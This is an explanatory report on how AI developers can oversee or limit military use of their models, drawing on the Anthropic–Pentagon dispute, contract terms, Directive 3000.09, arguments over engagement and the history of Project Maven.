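# Military work and AI developers' control over how their systems are used

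## What oversight of military use means and how armed forces buy AI

Large language models are computer programs, trained on very large bodies of text, that answer questions, analyse documents, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies build the most capable ones, known as frontier models, and armed forces and intelligence agencies are now among their customers. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, the model of the company Anthropic, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. (The department, called the Pentagon below, has also gone by the name Department of War since September 2025.)

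Governments paid for much of their earlier military technology and could set its terms. Bowne (2023) points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* that commercial industry pays for most AI development, and does so for civilian purposes. The Pentagon therefore buys a product that already comes with its developer's restrictions on use. People disagree about the value of these restrictions when the customer is a military. Some expect the developer to be able to see how the military uses its product and limit that use. Others expect the military to gradually weaken the restrictions, and a third group thinks private companies should not limit lawful military activity at all.

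*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude. An analyst might use it to summarise foreign-language reports, a planning staff to draft and compare courses of action, and a cyber unit to search software for weaknesses. Other uses of AI are closer to the firing of weapons. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The report also describes a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure, that refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational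 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

### Seeing, stopping and imposing a consequence

From here on, "oversight of use" means a developer's ability to see how customers use its system, stop a use, and impose a consequence when a customer breaks its terms. For example, an employee reading the logs might notice that one account has spent a week compiling journalists' home addresses. A filter could reject the request for the next address, and if the customer has broken the developer's terms, the developer could end the contract.

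A developer can have any one of these without the others. A supplier that receives usage records a month late may see every use, but too late to stop it. A model trained to decline certain requests will keep declining them on a computer its developer has never had access to, without the developer learning of it. A company with neither logs nor filters can still cancel a contract over a forbidden use, but it must rely on outside sources such as news reports to find out about it. Cancelling puts pressure on the customer only if the supplier would be hard to replace.

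### How the Pentagon buys frontier models

In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American AI companies signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. Harris and Cho report that the stated purpose was to speed up the department's adoption of advanced AI. Anthropic's contract was for two years. Even the full $200 million would have averaged $100 million a year, less than one per cent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue the company reported in February 2026.

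Supplying a model for a secret network takes security approval as well as a contract. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon's security agency cleared it to support classified projects, and Claude needed a further authorisation for use on government cloud systems. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, but not from Anthropic, with which it was by then in open dispute.

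The type of contract affects how much room there is to negotiate limits on use. The Pentagon can buy AI under the ordinary procurement regulations, which fix many terms, or through "other transaction" agreements, which are largely exempt from those regulations and leave more to negotiation. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they preferred contracts that were flexible, negotiated and quickly awarded. That flexibility helps the side with more bargaining power, since a supplier can write its own limits into a negotiated agreement but the customer can refuse to sign until they are removed.

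Many military users never deal with the developer. Defence contractors build models into products they sell to the government, such as software for analysing intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude reached the government partly this way, and that the companies running the platforms had agreed to Anthropic's terms for Pentagon use. Such terms have to be passed on in each contract between the developer and the military user. If the user breaks them, the developer may have a claim only against its own customer, the contractor, which may want to keep the Pentagon's business.

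### Five ways a model can reach a military user

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Whoever holds the file and the computers controls what happens on them, so much of a developer's oversight depends on where the file is stored. The table shows what a developer can in principle do on each route, before any contractual limits.

| Route | Log use | Block a use | Update the model | Withdraw it |
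|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | Yes | Yes, request by request | Yes, at any time | Yes, at once |
| Another company's platform | Only what the operator shares | Built-in refusals, plus any filters the operator runs | With the operator's help | With the operator's help |
| Air-gapped network | Only what the customer hands over | Built-in refusals, plus any filters the customer keeps running | Only if the customer installs a new version | No; it can only withhold the next version |
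| Edge deployment | Only what the device stores and the customer hands over | Built-in refusals and on-device filters | When the device connects, if the customer allows it | Only through a remote switch the customer has accepted |
| Openly published weights | No | Only until a user retrains the model | It can publish a new version, which nobody has to adopt | No |

A developer that runs its model on its own cloud can use classifiers, programs that flag or block forbidden requests or answers, and can change them overnight. OpenAI's classified agreement with the Pentagon relies on cloud deployment to enforce its limits. Military customers have reasons to dislike this arrangement, since it lets an outside company read what they type. Pentagon rules for AI-assisted programming that took effect on 8 September 2026 show how a buyer can limit what an outside company sees. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO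 Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that staff may not enter non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's own systems. For proprietary software, vendors must also guarantee that they will not share prompts or use them to train outside models, and let designated authorities audit and monitor use.

When another company runs the platform, that company keeps the logs and can shut the model down. The developer has only the access and control that its contract with the operator provides, which on a government system may be none. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model. A deployed model also does not change by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot patch Claude like conventional software and has to train a new model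 to replace the old one, and that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before approving it.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to the supplier. The developer delivers a copy of the AI system, and no record of its use leaves the site unless someone carries it out. Some suppliers provide a forward-deployed engineer, an employee with a security clearance who works alongside the users. The engineer may see much of how the system is used, but secrecy rules can forbid telling colleagues at head office who lack the clearance.

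Edge deployment means running the model on a device in the field, such as a drone, which may have to work while an enemy jams its radio link. A developer could build in a remote off switch, but a military buyer has reason to refuse one because an enemy might find it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights openly, an army that uses the model may not be its customer. Anyone can download the weights, and the developer may never learn that an army has done so. A licence can forbid military use, but the developer has to discover a breach before it can sue.

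### Usage policies, safety stacks and "all lawful uses"

Public debate about AI companies and the military often confuses three kinds of limit. A usage policy is a set of contract terms that bind customers and list what they may not use a developer's system for. A safety stack is the technical protection around a model, made up of safety training, filters and monitoring, and it takes effect whether or not anyone has agreed to it. A safety commitment is a developer's published promise about what it will not build, sell or permit, or about the conditions under which it will stop, and the developer can usually rewrite it when it chooses.

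A developer's usage policy and the software meant to enforce it can also fail to match. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some prompts it should have answered. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's public health work. The opposite mismatch, where a policy forbids uses that no software prevents, matters most in military sales, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had this mismatch.

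"All lawful uses", also worded "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes", is a contract term that lets the customer use a system for anything the law permits. It replaces the developer's own list of forbidden uses. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" wording. The version the Pentagon proposed to Anthropic also covered its contractors and subcontractors.

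An illegal use would still break such a contract. But the customer's own lawyers first decide what is legal, often in secret, and a supplier that cannot see the use cannot challenge their judgment. The contract also rules out only what the law already prohibits. Anthropic raised this problem in its objection on domestic surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The term does not by itself settle what happens to the safety stack, since a model can still decline lawful requests.

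In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which military or intelligence staff depend, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. On a plain reading, this requirement most affects systems run on the developer's own cloud, where a supplier has the most power to stop a use. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, describe this as a duty to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. The memorandum also tells agencies to adapt both open-source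 and commercial models and to arrange for the rapid adoption of models from several vendors, which makes any single supplier easier to replace.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

If a contract forbids only illegal uses, the Pentagon's own rules matter a great deal. The best known is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

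Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when to use force. The department must test them under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. A weapon must keep its attack within the time and area its operators intended, and if it cannot, it must stop the attack or request further input. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets restarts the process. Some systems are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and vessels against incoming attacks.

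The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike. The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 revision again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the revision did not change the phrase, which had long been central to the American position in United Nations talks. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive binds only the Pentagon and not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

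For developers of language models, the exclusions matter more than the approvals. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon system. A model that ranks possible targets for an officer who then gives the order may well fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes closing this gap by classifying the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This change would require a new definition.

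The senior review also doesn't show the supplier what happens to its model, since the approving officials all belong to the department. Outsiders learn little about the reviews. In 2023 a department spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive and to give the waiver's reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

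The directive is also department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress or a supplier's consent. The White House memorandum gave the Secretary 90 days, until early September 2026, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or curtail the human judgment that the 2023 text protects. A developer that relies on the 2023 wording when it signs an "all lawful uses" contract has no assurance that the wording will last as long as the contract.

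## The arguments for and against working with armed forces

Several companies have argued that they can do more to prevent misuse by supplying armed forces than by staying out. Their critics expect that working with the military will change the companies instead. The Pentagon's leaders and some defence executives object to companies trying to control military use at all, because they think elected officials should decide how the military uses AI within the law.

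### The case for supplying armed forces

One argument for working with armed forces is that a company that supplies them can learn what military staff ask a model to do, notice mistaken or harmful uses, and adjust its safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew on this reasoning in a memo to employees in February 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026), the company wanted to keep strengthening its security and monitoring systems as it learned from real deployments.

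Suppliers do receive a lot of information. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Under the July 2025 contracts, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could receive briefings on military missions and threats, test data for military tasks, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. A later amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations.

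This amounts to oversight only if the company sees the uses themselves and the employees who see them can act on what they learn. Briefings about missions are not enough. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that his company was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. Yet when Bloomberg News asked him whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know, according to The Intercept.

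A supplier can also build limits into the product that make unwanted uses difficult, whatever the contract permits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) relies heavily on this argument. The company accuses other labs of reducing their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. The blogger thezvi likewise concluded, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, that OpenAI's meaningful safeguards are its safety stack and its right to choose which model to deliver and to withdraw it.

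This argument holds only if the developer keeps control of the safeguards after the sale and the military tolerates being refused. There are signs that the military may not. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording. If so, the episode gives some support to the case for engagement, because a supplier got the wording removed in negotiations. Outsiders cannot check what replaced it, because the government redacted the corresponding passage in the next version.

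Built-in limits may also put a developer at a legal disadvantage. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as a procurement security law uses the term, by training it to decline certain tasks. On this reading, a customer can legally exclude a developer because of the same safeguard the developer cites as its reason for engaging.

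Developers also know a great deal about where their models fail, and a military that learns this from them may avoid relying on a model for the wrong task. The July 2025 contracts provide for such teaching. All four companies agreed to forecast risks from coming models and to take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations, and Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. Amodei warned the Pentagon in writing that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He offered joint research to improve their reliability, but the department did not accept.

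The value of such teaching depends on the developer reporting weaknesses even when this costs it sales, and on the customer acting on those reports. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that developers can be relied on to do their part. She told The Intercept that their risk forecasts have offered little evidence and have focused more on speculative dangers than on ordinary failures. In her view, companies that report on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest, and independent assessors would serve the public better.

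Microsoft made the best-known argument that working with armed forces lets a company influence the rules. Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) reported that some employees had urged the company not to bid for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract, writing that many of them did not want their work "used for waging war". In *Microsoft response*, the company's president, Smith (2018), answered that withdrawing would "reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate" about responsible use. He argued that governments could not handle autonomous weapons and similar developments wisely if the people who knew most about the technology withdrew from the debate. Employees who objected could ask to move to other work.

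Companies now have more formal routes to this influence. Under its 2025 contract, Google is to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI, and OpenAI expects to join a Pentagon working group with other AI developers, cloud providers and officials. For Smith's argument to hold, a supplier must gain influence that an outside expert lacks and use it to promote restraint. Companies that sell nothing to the military can still take part in public debate, so a contract adds access to private discussions.

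Smith's argument also relied on persuasion alone. Acquisition Talk's *Microsoft reaffirms support for DOD* (2018) quotes his later promise to give the military "all the technology we create. Full stop." Under that promise, Microsoft could still advise the military but had given up the option of withholding a product. Smith could point to some independence from the government, since Microsoft had sued it several times over surveillance and immigration, as Versano and Heath noted in their coverage of his appearance at a Lisbon technology conference that year.

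### If a careful supplier stays out

The substitution argument rests on the assumption that the military will buy AI from someone. If a careful company refuses the work, a less careful one will accept it, and the military will have much the same capability with weaker limits, so the careful company should stay. OpenAI comes close to this argument when it writes that the American military needs strong AI models and that its own agreement has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work.

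Events in 2026 support the assumption that another supplier will step in. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI to use their models on classified networks soon after Anthropic refused to drop its limits.

It is much harder to establish that the replacements were less careful. OpenAI claims that it was more careful. Its amended contract has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those two companies' classified-network contracts, so the difference may reflect which documents the government had released.

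The argument also holds only if the careful supplier replaces the careless one. The Pentagon now buys from several developers at once, so a user whose request is refused by one model may be able to try another. If so, a careful company adds to what the military can do without removing the less restricted option.

The substitution argument is also in tension with the argument for technical limits. A company has little power to insist on limits if rivals can easily replace it. But if they cannot, the military would lose something by its absence, which weakens the claim that staying out achieves nothing. The two arguments fit together best when they apply at different times. A company may be one of several candidates before it signs a contract, but replacing it becomes slow and expensive once military staff and software depend on its model.

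### The case against

Critics also worry that the supplier comes to depend on the customer. Once a company has hired staff and made plans around military revenue, refusing a request puts jobs and growth at risk. The Intercept makes a version of this argument when it discusses the companies' retreat from earlier bans on military work alongside their pursuit of the Pentagon's budget of nearly a trillion dollars. Bowne found that commercial AI firms regard the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its difficult procurement rules. This finding shows that firms have a motive to seek military work, but not that contracts weaken the limits they set on how their systems are used.

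Military contracts have so far been small compared with the largest developers' revenue. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars, more than its Pentagon contract offered, by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure is the company's own, and the US government also wanted to keep AI from those customers, so the example is weak evidence of how a supplier would respond to a demand from that government. The argument that revenue makes a supplier dependent applies more clearly to a small defence contractor with one main customer. A large developer would become dependent only if its military work grew a great deal or affected its other business, for instance because civilian customers followed the government's choice of supplier.

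Another objection, made by Khlaaf and West (2025) in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, is that corporate secrecy hides how developers build their models and military classification hides how armed forces use them. If a military breaks a supplier's terms, journalists and most legislators will probably not learn of it, so neither the military nor a company that tolerates the breach will face public consequences.

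The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" shows how little an outsider can establish. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document containing the phrase was the signed contract. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and the government later called the document a non-final version. None of this is evidence that anyone broke a contract. The objection would be much weaker if company staff with security clearances, or congressional committees, could inspect how a model is used and act on what they found.

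Critics also expect military uses of AI to expand. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) examines how commercial models come to be used for intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets. A general-purpose model can go from summarising reports to compiling information about people without being redesigned, because a military can give it different instructions or a developer can train it further on military data. Khlaaf and colleagues add that developers train these models partly on personal data, which is useful for surveillance whatever the developer intended. They argue that policymakers have focused on the risk of models helping someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected surveillance and targeting.

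Much of their evidence from 2024 consists of proposals and advertising. One contractor, for example, marketed software that would generate targeting reports from public sources. They also discuss Gospel and Lavender, AI systems used in Gaza, but acknowledge that neither is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Later events fit their prediction better. The July 2025 contracts paid for prototypes, and the Pentagon then added more products, though the government redacted their descriptions. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

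The objection about mission creep is strongest where the military can begin a new use without asking anyone. If an officer starts asking a model bought for general analysis about targets, this may need no new purchase, and the supplier then has no chance to object. Widening a contract is not by itself mission creep, since the supplier can decline each amendment.

The critics' last argument is about the meaning of "safety". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Society decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then show whether the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West give a scale that engineers use for this purpose, on which a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed at the strictest level, and once in ten at the most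 lenient.

They find no comparable figures behind AI developers' claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". They also object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set targets for its safeguards, because they think public deliberation should determine the acceptable level of risk. They think developers have kept the terms of safety engineering but loosened their meaning, which makes it easier for a military to adopt systems that would fail the older tests. Their main example from the Pentagon is Task Force Lima, which was meant to create a framework for evaluating foundation models but concentrated on general capabilities. Its work ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation.

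Khlaaf and West argue that the weakening starts with suppliers, whose looser methods displace stricter ones the military already had. Some military officials have been more cautious than the vendors. Khlaaf and West cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned of inherent security vulnerabilities in commercial models and did not recommend them for operational use. Their argument holds only if the new methods replace the old ones rather than add to them. The risk is greatest for software that advises officers, much of which falls outside Directive 3000.09 and its testing requirements.

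### Who should decide on lawful military use

According to the democratic-accountability argument, company limits are objectionable even when they work. Voters choose the officials who command the armed forces and the legislators who pass the laws governing them. A company that forbids a lawful use replaces the public's judgment with that of executives nobody elected. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, holds a strong version of this view. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes him warning of "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". Luckey would even let the government decide which customers he may sell to.

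Pentagon leaders share the central claim. Fortune (2026) reported Hegseth's statement that military AI should operate "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Officials also complained of too much private influence over critical government work, Axios reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Thayer (2026) makes a narrower version of the claim in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a court brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

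People on other sides of the debate accept part of this reasoning. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that private companies should not make decisions in war that are the responsibility of states, including decisions about a model's safeguards. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and is entitled to choose contractors that share its vision. But he rejected the demand that Anthropic supply its product for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

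The accountability argument is most persuasive when the law already addresses the use in question. Amodei's example of a gap in the law is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of a person's life, and Congress has not specifically decided whether the government should do this. Accountability also requires legislators and voters to know what the military does with AI, so the secrecy that hides breaches from the public also weakens democratic control over officials. In these cases, a company's limits may be the only ones in place, although the company has no democratic mandate to set them.

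Suppliers can also reply that "veto" is the wrong word, because a veto lets its holder stop a decision that others are willing to carry out. A company that declines certain terms withholds only its own product, and the government can still buy from a rival, build a system itself or ask Congress for new powers. When Judge Lin (2026) ruled in Anthropic's favour in March, she wrote that her order did not require the department to use the company's products or prevent it from moving to other providers. Her August ruling, also in Anthropic's favour, again left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

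This reply is weaker once a military depends on the product. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's software, which suggests that even a determined customer needs months to switch. If a model declines a lawful task during those months, the military may have no alternative. The appeals court took this concern seriously. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block functions the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised.

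When and how a supplier sets its limits therefore matters a great deal. The military can plan around limits stated before signing or choose another supplier, but it has no time to do either if the supplier imposes a restriction during an operation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never tried to restrict uses ad hoc, and he offered to help with a smooth transition to another provider. But Thayer argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage.

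### A bargaining example

A supplier's limit on the use of its model is likely to last when replacing the supplier would cost a military more than the forbidden use is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military already uses a model and wants to use it for something the supplier forbids. The new use is worth $40 million to the military, but replacing the supplier would cost $100 million in security approvals, rebuilt software, retraining and delay. The military does better to keep the supplier and accept the limit.

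Accepting the use would cost the supplier $60 million, because some employees would resign and some customers would leave. Giving up the contract would cost it $30 million in lost profit. Since giving up the contract is cheaper, the military should believe the supplier when it threatens to do so.

| Situation (all figures invented, in millions of dollars) | Value of the disputed use to the military | Military's cost of replacing the supplier | Supplier's cost of accepting | Supplier's cost of leaving | Likely result |
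|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 60 | 30 | The limit survives |
| A rival is ready to take over | 40 | 25 | 60 | 30 | The military switches and the use goes ahead |
| The government threatens a penalty | 40 | 100 | 60 | 230 | The supplier gives way |

The military's calculation changes if a rival already has security clearance and will accept the disputed use. If switching to that rival now costs $25 million, the military gains by replacing the original company. That company is still willing to leave, but its departure no longer prevents the use.

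The result would be different if every capable rival kept the same limit, because switching suppliers would then cost money without making the new use possible. This briefly seemed conceivable in February 2026. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*), and employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging their executives to resist Pentagon pressure. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon that same week, on terms that combined stated red lines with permission for "all lawful purposes".

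In the table, the government threatens to penalize a company that refuses by imposing $200 million in further losses. The penalty raises the cost of leaving to $230 million, far more than the cost of accepting, so a supplier that considers only costs will accept if it believes the threat. The military then gets the disputed use without having to replace the supplier.

Penalties can be much larger than the contract in dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the orders against Anthropic barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that the ban could cost it billions in revenue, though a company asking a court for relief has reason to give a high estimate of its losses.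 In October, 17 former senior security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. According to MeriTalk, they warned that developers cannot keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation like Anthropic's.

Anthropic refused anyway, which fits the example only if accepting looked even more costly or the company expected the courts to lift the penalty. Its leaders may also have been willing to give up a lot of money to avoid acting against their convictions. The example needs a similar adjustment to explain the Pentagon's conduct. According to Bond and Brumfiel, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so the disputed uses should have been worth little to it. But accepting a limit from one supplier may encourage others to ask for their own. If avoiding that precedent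 is worth another $80 million to the military in the example, the total rises to $120 million, and replacing the supplier becomes worthwhile even at the original cost of $100 million.

The example also helps explain why supporters and critics of engagement draw opposite conclusions from the dependence between a military and its supplier. As a military builds more of its work around a model, replacing the supplier becomes more expensive, which gives the military more reason to accept the supplier's limits. But as the supplier's military business grows, leaving would cost it more, which makes its refusals less believable. A long relationship could therefore strengthen or weaken the supplier's limits, depending on which cost grows faster.

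Both calculations assume that the supplier would find out about a forbidden use. If the supplier cannot see what the military does and nothing in the model blocks the use, the military can go ahead without asking, and the cost of replacing the supplier does not affect its decision.

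## Google and Project Maven: what happened after a supplier left

In 2018 Google decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. The programme continued with another supplier and became one of the US military's main targeting systems. Google later returned to defence work, and in 2026 it agreed to supply its models for classified use.

### Drone video and the 2018 protest

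The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone surveillance footage, with Google as the original technology partner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. At first, the software labelled objects in the footage, such as vehicles and buildings, so that analysts had less video to search by eye. Labelling can help an officer decide what to strike, though it is still some way from firing a weapon. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting workflows.

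Fortune (2018) reported on an open letter from researchers who worried that Google was giving the Pentagon engineering expertise and open-source "deep learning" technology, the kind of machine learning behind modern image recognition. If that description is right, Google could withdraw its engineers but not the software, since anyone may keep using open-source code.

AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* recounts how many Google employees learned of Project Maven from an internal blog post by an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to single out people to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google and later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, said that if the company had been able to do this work without internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line".

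Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, and several resigned. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. Google also published AI principles in 2018. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned from Google's main AI unit, cites the promise not to build AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people, or to help others build it. The principles also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Turner credits the principles with Google's decision that same year to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

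### From labelling images to recommending weapons

Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, took over the work and built what is now the Maven Smart System. The system combines information from more than 150 sources. Its display marks possible targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike areas with blue outlines. It also proposes which aircraft or other weapon, and which munition, to assign to each target.

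| Period | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2018, with Google | Labelled objects in drone video |
| 2021 | Supported the airlift from Kabul |
| 2022 | Supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces |
| 2026 | Combined satellite, drone, radar and signals data, marked possible targets and proposed weapons for them, including in the war with Iran |

The number of Maven users grew steeply as the system gained functions. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. A senior Pentagon research official said at a conference that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than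 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware gave a much lower figure of just over 20,000 active users around March 2026, but the two counts may define a user differently.

The Pentagon has also made the system harder to cancel. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, giving it its own line in the department's long-term budget. The Reuters story *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026) called Maven the military's primary AI operating system and noted that the software's use of Anthropic's Claude was a complication.

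Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. How much their approval means depends partly on how long they have to review each target. The head of the intelligence agency that then oversaw Maven said it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Using Maven, about 20 people in an Army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations in an hour, they could spend 72 seconds on each. In the war with Iran, the military struck targets more slowly than that. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping it strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

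IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team and thinks operators can hardly check hundreds of AI-selected targets for errors in a short time. It also reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Maven, has questioned whether the Pentagon's speed is compromising rigorous testing.

Whether this history counts as mission creep depends on what the Pentagon and its supplier first agreed. In 2018 the software only labelled drone images, and it now recommends weapons, so its functions have clearly expanded. Its purpose may have changed much less, because military analysts study drone footage partly to find targets, and Google's engineers already predicted in 2018 that the software would be used in targeting. The Pentagon also paid for the expansion through new contracts with a supplier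 that wanted the work. The programme seems to have grown in a foreseeable direction, rather than through a customer secretly going beyond an agreement. The Kabul airlift fits that account less well, since an evacuation has little to do with finding targets.

A supplier that had agreed only to label images would still have faced a series of new requests as the programme grew. It would have had to refuse one or accept a role in targeting.

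### Google's return to defence work

In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Some staff had already seen the company moving back towards military customers, and in May 2024 about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's Gemini models, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts. They were roughly 5% of the unit, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

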